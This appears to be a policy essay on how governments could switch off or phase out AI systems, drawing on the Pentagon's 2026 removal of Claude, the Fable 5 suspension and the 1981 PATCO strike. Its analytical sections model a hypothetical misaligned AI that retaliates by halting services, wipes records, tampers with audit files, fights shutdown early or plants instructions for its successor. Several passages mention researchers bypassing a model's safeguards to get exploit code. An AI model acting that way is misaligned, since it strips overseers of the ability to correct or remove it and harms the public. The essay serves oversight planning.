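Anthropic sued, and one federal judge found that the government's measures looked designed to punish the company, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). But the military's ban also rested on a second law, and an appeals court upheld the ban in September by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

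Claude had been on the military's classified networks since late 2024. Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to be running there. It mostly summarized large amounts of raw information. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons.

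A memo of 6 March from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, required commanders to remove Anthropic's products from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. The military also used Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Developers had built many of Maven's automated workflows with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Palantir would have to change the model and rebuild parts of its software, according to a source quoted in a Reuters story in Air Force Times.

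### How long the removal took

Early estimates of how long the switch would take ranged from minutes to a year and a half, mainly because people were estimating different tasks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The military also has to certify any new system before it can run on a classified network, which one contractor told Reuters could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification would take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

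The deadline also moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. Davies's March memo allowed 180 days from its own date, which moved the deadline to 2 September, and a second memo on 2 April restarted the 180 days, which moved it to 29 September. The two memos were almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk (Breaking Defense, 2026).

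In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. In early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The removal had taken just over seven months, more than five weeks longer than Hegseth first allowed. The Korean news site iNews24, relaying a BBC report of 5 October, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

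Maven may have switched from Claude well before the rest. Michael said in September that all the work on it had moved "months ago", though he had a reason to make the removal sound smooth. The Marine Corps had certainly moved early, since one of its colonels said on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). If Michael was right, replacing Claude in Maven could have taken as little as four or five months.

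The whole removal took seven months, well below the 12 to 18 months that Saunders expected for certification alone. The Pentagon probably hurried the approvals, and it had a head start, because OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's formal blacklisting. The available models were also improving quickly. In March an IT contractor said that Claude was the best and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, according to Michael, Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Michael was hardly neutral, but six months is long enough for a rival model to catch up.

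### Claude in the Iran war

The United States was at war with Iran when the phase-out began. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026), citing CBS News, reports that the military kept using Claude in its operations there after the ban. Stanley's remark in March confirmed this.

The rules allowed for this, since Davies said in her March memo that she could let a unit keep Claude beyond the six months for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists". Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that any unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Premise 2 of the argument was therefore a ground for delay under the order. Davies also warned in the memo that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in the Pentagon's daily operations, with "potential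 catastrophic risks to the warfighter".

Officials who believed that Claude might cause a catastrophe at any moment would not have kept it running through a war. They thought either that the danger was smaller or less immediate than the memo suggested, or that losing Claude during the fighting would be worse. The decision is weak evidence of how they weighed those risks, because the ban was also a move in a dispute over contract terms. It does show that the military was willing to pay for new software and put up with months of inconvenience, but not to lose a tool it was using in combat before it had a replacement.

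This is also why there was so little visible damage over the seven months. Interrupting intelligence analysis in wartime can cause harm very quickly, so a gap of even a few days could have been serious. The military avoided a gap by keeping Claude running until each replacement was ready.

### Users who expected a reversal

Many users did not want to give Claude up. One official, who thought the change wasteful, said staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". A Pentagon technologist said some people were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. Someone would later have to rebuild each workflow they finished.

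Others delayed because they did not believe the ban would last. Hegseth had called the decision final, but the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the six months were up. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. If a minister's staff doubt that an order will last, they have a reason to postpone the work it requires, which lengthens the time to replace an AI even if the AI does nothing.

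Nobody has measured how much of the delay came from reluctant users and how much from certification. The resistance did not stop the removal, and the people quoted mostly complained that the alternatives were worse or that the change wasted effort. Staff might resist an order to shut down a misaligned AI less if they could see the evidence against the AI, or more if they thought lives depended on it.

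Michael said in September that, regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic, the Pentagon had been mistaken to be "solely reliant on one model". His argument was mainly commercial: the leading model changed every month, or perhaps every week, so a military tied to one supplier could be left with a poor model. A second model would also have shortened the removal. In February the military had no other publicly known large language model on its classified networks, so most of the work could not move until approvals were granted.

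### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June withdrawal was much faster. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two versions of one model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and offered Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations for defending software against attack. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

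| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | A US export control order bars foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 14 June | More than a hundred technology executives ask the government to lift the ban |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations have Mythos 5 back |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
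| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order arrived at 5:21pm and took effect immediately. It covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Premise 3 of the argument is about services that a government cannot separate, whereas here the company could not separate one group of users from another.

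Anthropic objected to the order but complied. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order followed from a misunderstanding about a minor flaw, and that the government had given the company no specific details in writing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico story that Bove cites in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). But a company that rents out a model from its own computers can turn it off in an evening, and a government with legal power over the company can force it to.

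All of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and so did its rivals' models. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, the software company Cosmic's account of its own product, explains that Cosmic's AI agents switched automatically to Opus 4.8 during the suspension and stayed on it after 1 July unless the customer changed them back.

People who defend computer networks complained the most. By then, Mythos had found 23,019 security issues in software, 6,202 of them serious, according to InfoQ (2026). The executives wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", and Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said it cut short a period in which companies were learning what the model could do. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports both views. Other security experts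 thought the loss mattered less and told companies that run industrial equipment that they did not need Mythos, according to BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026).

None of these accounts describes a service that stopped, which is unsurprising because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. No agency could have closed an office or let its clerks go in that time because it was relying on the model. The case therefore shows how quickly a government can have a model switched off, but it provides almost no evidence about dependence.

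Fable 5 also came back with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained and which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But the filter also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passed them to Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the returned model worse. If a government withdraws an AI to have it repaired, the public may get back a less useful one.

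### What the government was prepared to lose

The government gave the military six months to stop using Claude but gave Fable 5's customers no notice. The difference makes sense if the government was weighing its own losses. Removing Claude at once would have hurt its forces in a war, whereas most of those who lost Fable 5 were private customers, many of them abroad. Mishcon de Reya pointed out that British firms had lost a leading model through a decision in which neither they nor their government had a say.

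When the June order did affect the government, it was soon relaxed. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*), but two weeks after the order, federal agencies were among the first organisations to regain it. According to InfoQ, the White House had signalled that the ban might be temporary. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Fable repaired and back on sale "as soon as possible".

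The US government was divided over whether it could do without Anthropic. On 10 June, more than three months into the military's phase-out, federal agencies were asking for Mythos and for clear rules on using it, as Kelley and DiMolfetta report in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026). The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's newest model while other parts of the department were removing its older ones.

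The June order strengthened the government's bargaining position with Anthropic, which promised to give officials early access to its most powerful models, set up teams to work on government priorities and provide computing power for official tests. Bove notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while facing the risk of another shutdown. The threat was easy to believe because the government had already carried it out once, with little harm to itself. It would have been less convincing if the model had been paying pensions.

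One lawyer told Bloomberg Government that using it might lead other AI companies to stop cooperating voluntarily with official safety tests. OpenAI's next three models went through a government preview before their wider release in July, but the government had required it, so this is little evidence of whether the company would have volunteered.

### Replacing a model and replacing AI

In both cases, nearly everyone who lost access to one AI model switched to another. Switching models is a much smaller change than going back to having people do the work on paper. The benefits office in the earlier example would have needed hundreds of extra clerks to do that.

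The only reported example of doing without AI is from the early weeks of the military's phase-out, when some staff went back to searching large data sets by hand in Microsoft Excel. They could do this because Claude had been on the classified networks for less than a year and a half, so people still remembered the old way. Another official complained in September that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. But the government's system did not let him build AI agents or connect the AI to his email, so he was not comparing one model with another.

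Switching models helps only if the second model lacks the fault that made ministers remove the first. Let q be the chance that the second model has the same fault if the first one does. Suppose ministers put the probability of misalignment (p) at 0.7 and the harm it would do (H) at 100, so they expect 70 units of harm from leaving the first model on. Doing without AI causes 60 units of harm but prevents all 70, for a net gain of 10. Switching models causes only 25 units of harm, but it prevents only 70 × (1 − q).

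| Chance of a shared fault (q) | Harm prevented by switching | Net gain from switching | Net gain from doing without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56 | 31 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 3 | 10 |

Above 0.5, ministers would do better to bear the larger cost and manage without AI.

In June, the chance that a replacement model shared Fable 5's fault seems to have been close to 1. Anthropic tested at least eight other models from three companies, and all of them could write the demonstration code that had alarmed the government. Customers who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 were therefore using models with the same ability. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale, but other companies could easily have checked it.

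Similarly, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms but ended up with some of the same terms from its new supplier, OpenAI. OpenAI at first accepted the military's demand for unrestricted use. After a backlash from the public and its own staff, it hastily added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

Other faults vary much more between models. In the experiment by Migliarini and colleagues, for instance, some models gave self-serving advice about their replacement far more often than others. A government that had tested its second model for the fault in question could therefore reasonably think q was low. But it would know less about the model's other faults. Kahn expects people who have learned to catch Claude's mistakes to keep looking for those while its replacement makes different ones. Because of such mistakes, a benefits office could wrongly refuse people for weeks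 before anyone noticed the pattern.

Nobody has reported that either model tried to prevent its removal, and nobody had accused either of pursuing its own aims. The military could therefore announce its plans six months ahead and keep using Claude to handle secret intelligence in the meantime. If the Pentagon had believed Claude was misaligned, those six months would have been the most dangerous part of the removal, because Claude would have had access to the systems, time to act and a reason to make its replacements fail.

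## Staged, partial and function-by-function withdrawal

The Pentagon removed Claude gradually, so it never had to choose between keeping all of it and losing all of it at once. Under premise 3 of the argument that an AI administration has leverage, ministers do face that choice, with no option in between. If premise 3 is false, ministers may not have to tolerate the AI even if a full shutdown would do too much damage.

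Staged withdrawal removes the AI in steps, and ministers can stop or change course after each step. Partial withdrawal leaves the AI in place with less authority, for example letting it recommend a licence but not issue one. Function-by-function withdrawal removes the AI from one service completely while it still runs others.

Governments can combine the three forms of withdrawal. Staging sets the timing, partial withdrawal limits the AI's authority, and function-by-function withdrawal reduces the list of services it runs. A benefits agency could use all three by having officials approve every new claim for two months, then taking payments away from the AI while the same AI continued to dispatch ambulances. A government could also use one form alone, for example by taking licensing away overnight or permanently capping the payments an AI can make.

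Partial withdrawal is often the cheapest form, but it works only if people really check what the AI does. In the imaginary benefits office, clerks who decided ten claims a day had about 48 minutes for each. If the 20 who remain had to approve all 1,000 of the AI's daily recommendations, they would have less than ten minutes per claim, and about three minutes if the caseload tripled. Many would sign whatever appeared on the screen. They would do better to decide 200 randomly chosen claims a day properly, as long as the AI could not tell in advance which ones.

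The office could also have a second AI check the first, but a copy of the same model would be a poor choice. Mohseni considers monitors that come from the same population of AI systems they monitor. If these monitors would normally catch 80 percent of misconduct but a quarter of them are misaligned too, they catch only 60 percent.

### The sums for each service

In the running example, with p at 0.4, ministers expect 40 units of harm from leaving the AI on and 60 from a full shutdown. Suppose auditors can divide the 40 units among the three services.

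| Service | Expected harm removed | Cost of interruption | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Payments | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Emergency dispatch | 5 | 30 | −25 |
| All three | 40 | 60 | −20 |

Removing the AI from every function fails the test, removing it from licensing alone passes easily, and removing it from payments narrowly fails. If the agency takes 4 units to prepare a payments substitute that is ready on day four instead of day seven, the harm from interruption falls from 25 to 10. Removing the AI from payments then totals 14, including preparation, and prevents 20, so it passes too. The AI keeps running dispatch, because removing it would do six times as much harm as it prevented.

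Under this plan, the public can expect 5 units of harm from the AI that still runs dispatch and 19 from the withdrawal. The total, 24, is much lower than under either choice in premise 4.

Proof that the AI was misaligned would not change the answer for dispatch, because the expected harm would rise from 5 to 12.5, still well below 30. But leaving a system known to be working against the public in control of ambulances makes sense only if ministers can isolate it, so that it sees emergency calls and ambulances but cannot reach public money, other agencies' records or the officials who award contracts.

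Without good isolation, the AI might shift its misconduct to the job it still had. If the probability of misalignment (p) were 0.4, more than 70 percent of the harm from licensing and payments would have to shift to dispatch before ministers should withdraw the AI from dispatch as well. If they were certain of misalignment, a fifth would be enough. Ministers therefore need better isolation the more they distrust the AI.

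The division of harm by service is the least reliable part of the calculation. Auditors would have to guess at the split, and some misconduct, such as giving ministers false figures, belongs to no single service. But the decision on licensing does not require a very accurate estimate, since it would still be justified if the true figure were 6 instead of 15.

Leaving dispatch with the AI also need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people as long as they can still make the important decisions, replace the system and revise the arrangement. If ministers left the AI in dispatch and then let the last trained dispatcher retire, they would give up the option of replacing the AI.

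### What ministers learn along the way

Staging also helps because each step can produce evidence. Suppose clerks are about to take over licensing and read the AI's old files. They think there is a 40 percent chance that the files will look bad enough to raise p to 0.7, and a 60 percent chance that they will look clean enough to lower it to 0.2.

If p rises to 0.7, removing the AI from payments prevents 35 units of expected harm, which justifies the 25 units lost to interruption even without a substitute. If p falls to 0.2, removal prevents only 10 units, and ministers should leave the AI in place. Waiting for the files gains an average of 4 units, whereas removing the AI from payments immediately would lose an average of 5. In a full shutdown, ministers have no such chance to learn before they commit.

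### Services that stop together

This plan fails if the services cannot be separated. If removing the AI from licensing also stopped payments and dispatch, ministers would again face a full shutdown, with a cost of 60 and a benefit of 40.

It would often be unclear whether removing the AI from licensing would bring everything down. If it did, the public would lose 55 more units from the interruption, but the AI's other misconduct would also stop, saving 25. Since removing it from licensing alone gains 10, the step is worth taking if the chance of bringing everything down is less than one in three. Engineers could probably find out by cutting the AI off from licensing for an hour on a quiet night, with ambulance staff standing by.

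It may also be possible to withdraw only part of a service that looks indivisible. Estonia, for example, suspended the online functions of its identity cards but kept the cards valid as travel documents.

### Retaliation

A misaligned AI might respond to losing one service by stopping the others. Let q be the probability that it stops payments and dispatch as soon as ministers take licensing away. If it did, the public would lose another 55 units, so removing licensing is worthwhile only if 15 is greater than 5 + 55q, which requires q to be below about 0.18.

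An AI that wanted to protect claimants would have no reason to cut off their money, so only a misaligned AI is likely to retaliate. Since ministers put the chance of misalignment at 0.4, a q of 0.18 means a misaligned AI would retaliate about 45 percent of the time. If ministers thought retaliation was more likely than that, then by this calculation they should leave the AI in charge of licences.

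The calculation leaves out how ministers would respond. An AI that stopped pensions to keep control of licences would have shown that it was misaligned. With p at 1, ministers would expect 100 units of harm from keeping it, compared with 60 from a full shutdown. Since the public would also already be losing the services, ministers should finish the shutdown.

Once ministers are ready to do that, the risk of retaliation is no longer a reason to hold back. If a misaligned AI retaliates, they lose 60 but prevent a loss of 100, a gain of 40. If it gives up licensing quietly, they lose 5 but prevent a loss of 37.5, a gain of 32.5. If the AI was not misaligned, they lose 5. Averaged over these cases, taking licensing away is worth 10 + 7.5q, which is positive however likely retaliation is.

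That result assumes the AI can do no more damage than a shutdown would. If it also wiped the payment records, doubling the public's loss to 120, the step would be worth 10 − 52.5q, which is again positive only if q is below about 0.19. So the value of the step depends less on whether the AI would retaliate than on whether it could destroy something ministers need to restore the services.

### Why the AI might act early

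An AI that could follow this reasoning would usually give up licensing, because fighting to keep it would mean losing everything. But it might expect to lose everything anyway. Saklakov notes that an AI certain to be shut down might confront people immediately, since it has nothing to gain by waiting.

Suppose the AI runs licensing, payments and dispatch, and values each job at 10. It thinks stopping the services has a 30 percent chance of making ministers back down and a 70 percent chance of getting it shut down, so fighting is worth 9 (30 percent of 30). If it would lose only licensing by giving way, giving way is worth 20 and it should accept. If it also expects to lose payments in the spring and dispatch in the summer, giving way might be worth only 5, and it should fight.

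The AI should also fight sooner rather than later, because the harm it could do by stopping the services falls from 60 units today to 55 once it has lost licensing and 30 once it has lost payments too. A gradual withdrawal therefore has the same commitment problem as a shift in military power. Ministers would like to promise that each step is the last, but the AI has little reason to believe them.

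Ministers could keep the later steps secret. On the same figures, the AI would give way as long as it thought the chance of complete removal was below about 73 percent, so ministers would only need to leave it in some doubt. Even that could be hard, because an ambulance service has to pay the dispatchers it trains, and the AI may run the payroll. Secrecy would also lose the help of an honest AI, which could otherwise explain its work to the people replacing it.

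Ministers can more easily keep the AI in doubt if they really have not decided. If they will settle the future of payments only after reading the licensing files, they have no secret plan for the AI to uncover. The AI also has a reason to behave well in the meantime, but just as much reason to tamper with the files.

### Offering the AI a smaller job

Ministers could instead offer the AI a continuing role, such as running dispatch in isolation for as long as it did so properly. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give a general reason for such offers. They argue that under present law people and advanced AI systems will probably be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would greatly harm both. They propose giving AI systems basic private law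 rights like those of corporations, because an AI that can own property and make contracts has something to lose by fighting.

Mohseni replies that such rights prevent conflict only while the AI gains more from trading with people than from breaking the deal, and that this will stop being true as AI systems come to need people less. The reply is weaker for an AI that runs on the government's own computers, because that AI depends on the government to keep running.

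A promise to give the AI a smaller job is also more credible than it looks. In the example, removing the AI from dispatch causes a loss of 30 and prevents a loss of at most 12.5, so ministers would want to keep the promise even if the AI proved to be misaligned. If they then trained dispatchers who could take over within a day, removal would cause a loss of only 10, and proof of misalignment would give them a reason to break the promise. This training would protect the public, but it would also make the promise worth less to the AI.

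An open-ended role might also make a misaligned AI less destructive than a fixed leaving date would. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a very powerful AI with a long time horizon would limit the harm it does to people because it benefits from what they produce. Trying to make such an AI short-sighted could backfire by encouraging it to take resources in particularly harmful ways.

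A set date for withdrawing the AI could have a similar effect. Suppose the AI can quietly divert one unit of money a month, or take 10 at once by wrecking the payment system, which does 40 units of harm. With two years left, it can get 24 by diverting money slowly. With six months left, it would get only 6 that way, so it takes the 10. But the paper is about an AI that people cannot punish, and ministers who can still switch theirs off have other ways to discourage it from doing this.

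### The harm that slow withdrawal allows

All of this takes time, and the AI can keep doing harm until it is removed. If the 20 units of expected harm in payments are spread evenly over a year, each month of delay reduces the harm that withdrawal can prevent by about 1.7 units. A substitute that lowers the total cost to 14 is therefore worth having only if it is ready within about three and a half months.

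Delay is much more dangerous if the AI might do something catastrophic. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each month of a disaster that does 500 units of harm. Over a year, the expected harm is about 57 units, almost as much as an immediate shutdown would cause, and each step of the withdrawal would also harm the public. Ministers who believed this should shut everything down at once unless they could complete a staged withdrawal in much less than a year.

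### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

An AI that retaliated would in effect remove most of a service's workforce overnight. The US government faced something similar in August 1981, when most of the country's air traffic controllers went on strike and the government refused to take them back.

Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), wanted higher pay and a 32-hour week. Its members rejected a tentative deal by 13,495 votes to 616. At 7am on 3 August about 12,300 of them began an illegal strike, which grounded roughly 35 percent of the nation's 14,200 daily commercial flights, according to *A System in Turmoil*, a history by their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Four hours later President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return or lose their jobs. About 875 went back, and the FAA fired some 11,400. It had about 16,375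 controllers before the strike and about 4,200 afterwards.

Many strikers had expected the government to give in. *More Than a Labor Dispute* (Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz) quotes one who "thought Reagan was bluffing" and reports that the controllers were certain the airlines could not do without them. They believed, in effect, premises 1 and 2 of the argument.

They were wrong about premise 2, largely because the government had prepared. According to *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike*, a Dollars & Sense article critical of the government, the FAA had published its plans for handling a strike the previous November, under President Carter. PATCO had threatened in May to strike on 22 June, so officials had more than two months' warning. When the walkout came, about 3,000 supervisors went back to directing aircraft, and the armed forces eventually lent around 800 controllers.

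The plan also cut controllers' workload. Under a scheme called "Flow Control 50", airlines had to cancel about half their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports. Controllers kept aircraft up to 30 miles apart. They gave priority to medical emergencies, presidential flights, military necessity and flights carrying critical FAA staff. Small private planes had the lowest priority, and those weighing 12,500 pounds or less could not fly on instruments. The FAA never needed its harsher national plan, which would have dictated airline schedules, routes and altitudes.

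It worked better than the strikers had expected. Federal accident investigators found that the system could handle 75 to 83 percent of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike, according to NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*. They surveyed 45 facilities in August and September and concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure in order to keep aircraft flying.

Airlines were losing money on the cancelled flights, and Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier* raised the question of whether they would press the government to rehire some of the strikers. The government held out, though the FAA eventually reinstated 440 people who had appealed.

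Restoring the full service took far longer. The table shows how many controllers were qualified to work every position in their area.

| Date | Fully qualified controllers |
|---|---|
| July 1981 | 13,200 |
| After the strike | 3,400 to 5,000 |
| September 1985 | 8,300 |
| September 1990 | 10,800 |

The lower post-strike figure comes from a GAO official's testimony, *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986). The higher one comes from GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991), which reports that by September 1990 the total workforce was back to its old size but still about 2,400 fully qualified controllers short.

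More than 45,000 people applied to the FAA within four weeks. But controllers had needed four to five years to qualify before the strike, and they still needed about half that after the government relaxed the promotion rules. Only 58 percent of the new recruits passed the FAA's academy. Four years after losing 243 fully qualified controllers, the centre that controls New York's high-altitude traffic had replaced 57 of them.

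The early finding on safety did not last either. In 1986 the Flight Safety Foundation, a consultant hired by GAO, concluded that the system was less safe than before the strike, and GAO recommended restricting traffic until more controllers had qualified. This is consistent with the 1981 finding, because there were fewer flights to handle then. The FAA lifted the last special restrictions in December 1983. By 1985, six facilities serving northern New Jersey were handling 18 percent more traffic than before the strike with 44 percent fewer fully qualified controllers. Much of the danger seems to have come from restoring traffic before there were enough qualified controllers to handle it. A benefits office that replaced its AI with clerks would face the same temptation to resume full service before enough clerks were trained.

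It took a few days to replace the striking controllers well enough to run a reduced service, and more than nine years to restore the old one. Leverage depends mostly on how quickly a reduced service can be running, so the strikers had less of it than one would expect from their skills.

An AI administration could be harder to replace than the air traffic controllers who went on strike in 1981. The FAA had 3,000 supervisors to draw on, and few agencies that had let their clerks go would have a similar reserve. The strikers also left the radar and flight records intact, which an AI might not do. On the other hand, the strikers chose the date, and the government lost them all in one morning. Ministers withdrawing an AI function by function could choose when each service lost its workforce, unless the AI stopped work first.

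### Which step should come first

Ministers could start with the function that is easiest to replace. In the example, this is licensing. Replacing the AI there brings an immediate gain of 10, gives clerks practice and opens the AI's files to inspection, and a mistake would be easy to reverse. But a misaligned AI would learn that it is under suspicion while it can still stop payments and dispatch.

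Ministers could instead start with the AI's most dangerous powers, such as deleting records, moving large sums and deciding who may log in, which are small parts of its work. An AI can dispatch ambulances without permission to erase the payment history, so removing that permission would barely affect the public. It would also let ministers accept a higher risk of retaliation when they withdraw other functions. While the AI can wipe the records, taking licensing away is too risky once q passes 0.19, but if engineers have already copied the records somewhere it cannot reach, ministers can take licensing away however likely retaliation is.

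If the AI runs a shared layer, such as the login system, it makes sense to replace that layer first, because every later step would otherwise depend on the AI's cooperation. But a shared layer is usually the hardest part to replace. Engineers would have to build a second login system beside the first and move services to it one at a time, much as Carillion's customers moved their contracts, and the AI would probably notice.

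A small group that controls a shared route can lose its leverage quickly once someone else is ready to take over. On 10 August 1981, Canadian controllers at Gander, Newfoundland, refused to handle flights into the United States, which threatened air travel between America and Europe. According to the historian Joseph McCartin, the head of the FAA, J. Lynn Helms, arranged for two military radar planes and a navy cruiser to direct traffic over the Atlantic, then telephoned a Canadian official to tell him. The controllers suspended their boycott, but they were also under pressure from their own government, and McCartin does not claim that Helms's threat decided the matter.

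The best order of withdrawal depends on how strongly ministers suspect the AI. If p is low, the main risk is disrupting services for no reason, so they should begin with the functions that are easiest to replace and to give back to the AI. If p is high, they should first take away the powers that would let the AI obstruct them or destroy records, in a single night if possible, to give it the least time to react. They can then remove it from licensing and payments, and leave it running dispatch until people are ready to answer the calls.

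## Preparing in advance to switch an AI off

A government can make a future shutdown more believable by reducing the harm it would do or by making it harder for ministers to back down. In the running example, a full shutdown does 60 units of harm (C), half of it from losing ambulance dispatch for three days. Having trained dispatchers who could take over within half a day would cut the harm from losing dispatch from 30 to 5, and C to 35. With H at 100, ministers would then shut the AI down once p passed 0.35. The threshold was the same in the earlier example, where ministers would lose the equivalent of 25 units by breaking a public pledge.

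An AI deciding whether to misbehave should find these two threats equally believable, but the results differ greatly if the threats fail to deter it. When p is 0.4, ministers with trained dispatchers would do 35 units of harm to prevent an expected 40, while ministers bound only by the pledge would do 60 to prevent the same 40.

### Falling back to a weaker model

One way to make switching off an AI less disruptive is a "safe fallback", a plan for quickly moving each of its jobs to a weaker but more trusted model, or to no AI at all, if the AI becomes suspect. The idea resembles the rule that hospitals must have backup power. Its supporters want regulators to require it because a developer earns money while its model is running, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

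The proposal dates from 2024, when GPT-5 was still hypothetical, and its main example is a company that uses GPT-5 to watch for intruders on its network. In the example, OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are working together on a cyberattack. It warns every customer that uses the model for cyberdefence and immediately sends their requests to GPT-4 instead, rewording them to suit the older model. OpenAI also makes its alarms more sensitive, and the company puts human experts on call. Everyone has agreed on these steps and tested them beforehand. GPT-5 returns to service once engineers have understood and fixed the problem.

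The proposal was tentative and based on about 15 hours of thought. It did not settle what each service should fall back to, or whether the idea deserved priority over other AI policy work. Part of it has since proved practical. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, Cosmic's agents automatically switched to an older model.

Keeping an old model ready to take over costs money, and service gets worse during the switch. Developers retire old models, so a government might have to pay for one that nobody else wanted. The old model might not cope with rules that had grown to 4,000 pages since it last did the job. A misaligned AI could also leave instructions in the case files for its successor to follow, and a weaker model might be less likely to recognise them as a trick.

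### Staff in reserve

Keeping all the old staff would cancel most of the savings from automation, but a fallback only needs enough people for a minimum service. The imaginary benefits office saves $4 million a year by cutting 80 clerks. Suppose it pays 60 of them $3,000 a year each to stay on call and practise for two days. That costs $180,000 a year, less than 5 percent of the saving. The 60 reserve clerks and the 20 who remain could decide 800 of the 1,000 daily claims, or 600 if a third of the reserve failed to turn up.

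This arrangement would not last indefinitely. The people in the reserve would get older, and if the caseload tripled, the same people could decide only about a quarter of the claims. The office would have to train newcomers who had never done the job full time. The 20 remaining clerks could teach them if the clerks still decided some claims from start to finish.

An ambulance service that switches off its AI dispatcher cannot wait for retired staff to drive in. It would need some human dispatchers on every shift, perhaps taking one call in ten to stay in practice. This is expensive, but only the most urgent services need it.

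### What a drill would measure

A drill can measure time to replace, which ministers can only guess at if the fallback exists only on paper. Managers could choose a district and an hour at random, disconnect the AI there, and record how long it took for a person to answer a call and for ambulances to meet the minimum standard again. The second figure is the time to replace. For example, if the standard required crews to reach nine in ten emergencies within 20 minutes, and they met it again after 12 hours, the estimate for that district would be 12 hours. If managers ended the drill after six hours with crews still too slow, they would know only that time to replace was longer than six hours.

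A drill in one district could make the whole country look better prepared than it is, because neighbouring districts can lend staff they would need themselves in a national shutdown. The AI could stand by during the first drills, ready to take over if too many callers were waiting. This would protect patients, but staff might take fewer risks and learn less.

Drills matter because fallbacks become slower to start as phone numbers change, people leave and passwords expire. Suppose the dispatch fallback takes half a day to start just after a drill, about five hours longer for each month since, and three days if there are no drills at all. Suppose also that each drill does 0.125 units of harm, because one of 40 districts loses proper dispatch for half a day. The last two columns multiply the harm from losing dispatch by the chance of having to do without the AI that year, then add the harm from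 the drills.

| Drills a year | Average time to replace | Yearly harm at a 2% chance | Yearly harm at a 12% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 days | 0.60 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.7 days | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 days | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 days | 0.66 | 1.5 |

If misalignment were the only reason to remove the AI, with a 2 percent chance each year, one or two drills would be enough. If long technical faults were also likely to stop it about once a decade, quarterly drills would be worthwhile. The risk of ordinary faults may therefore be the easiest way to justify the expense to a finance ministry. The table also leaves out deterrence, though a well-rehearsed fallback could prevent misconduct even in years when nobody used it.

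### Exit plans for outside suppliers

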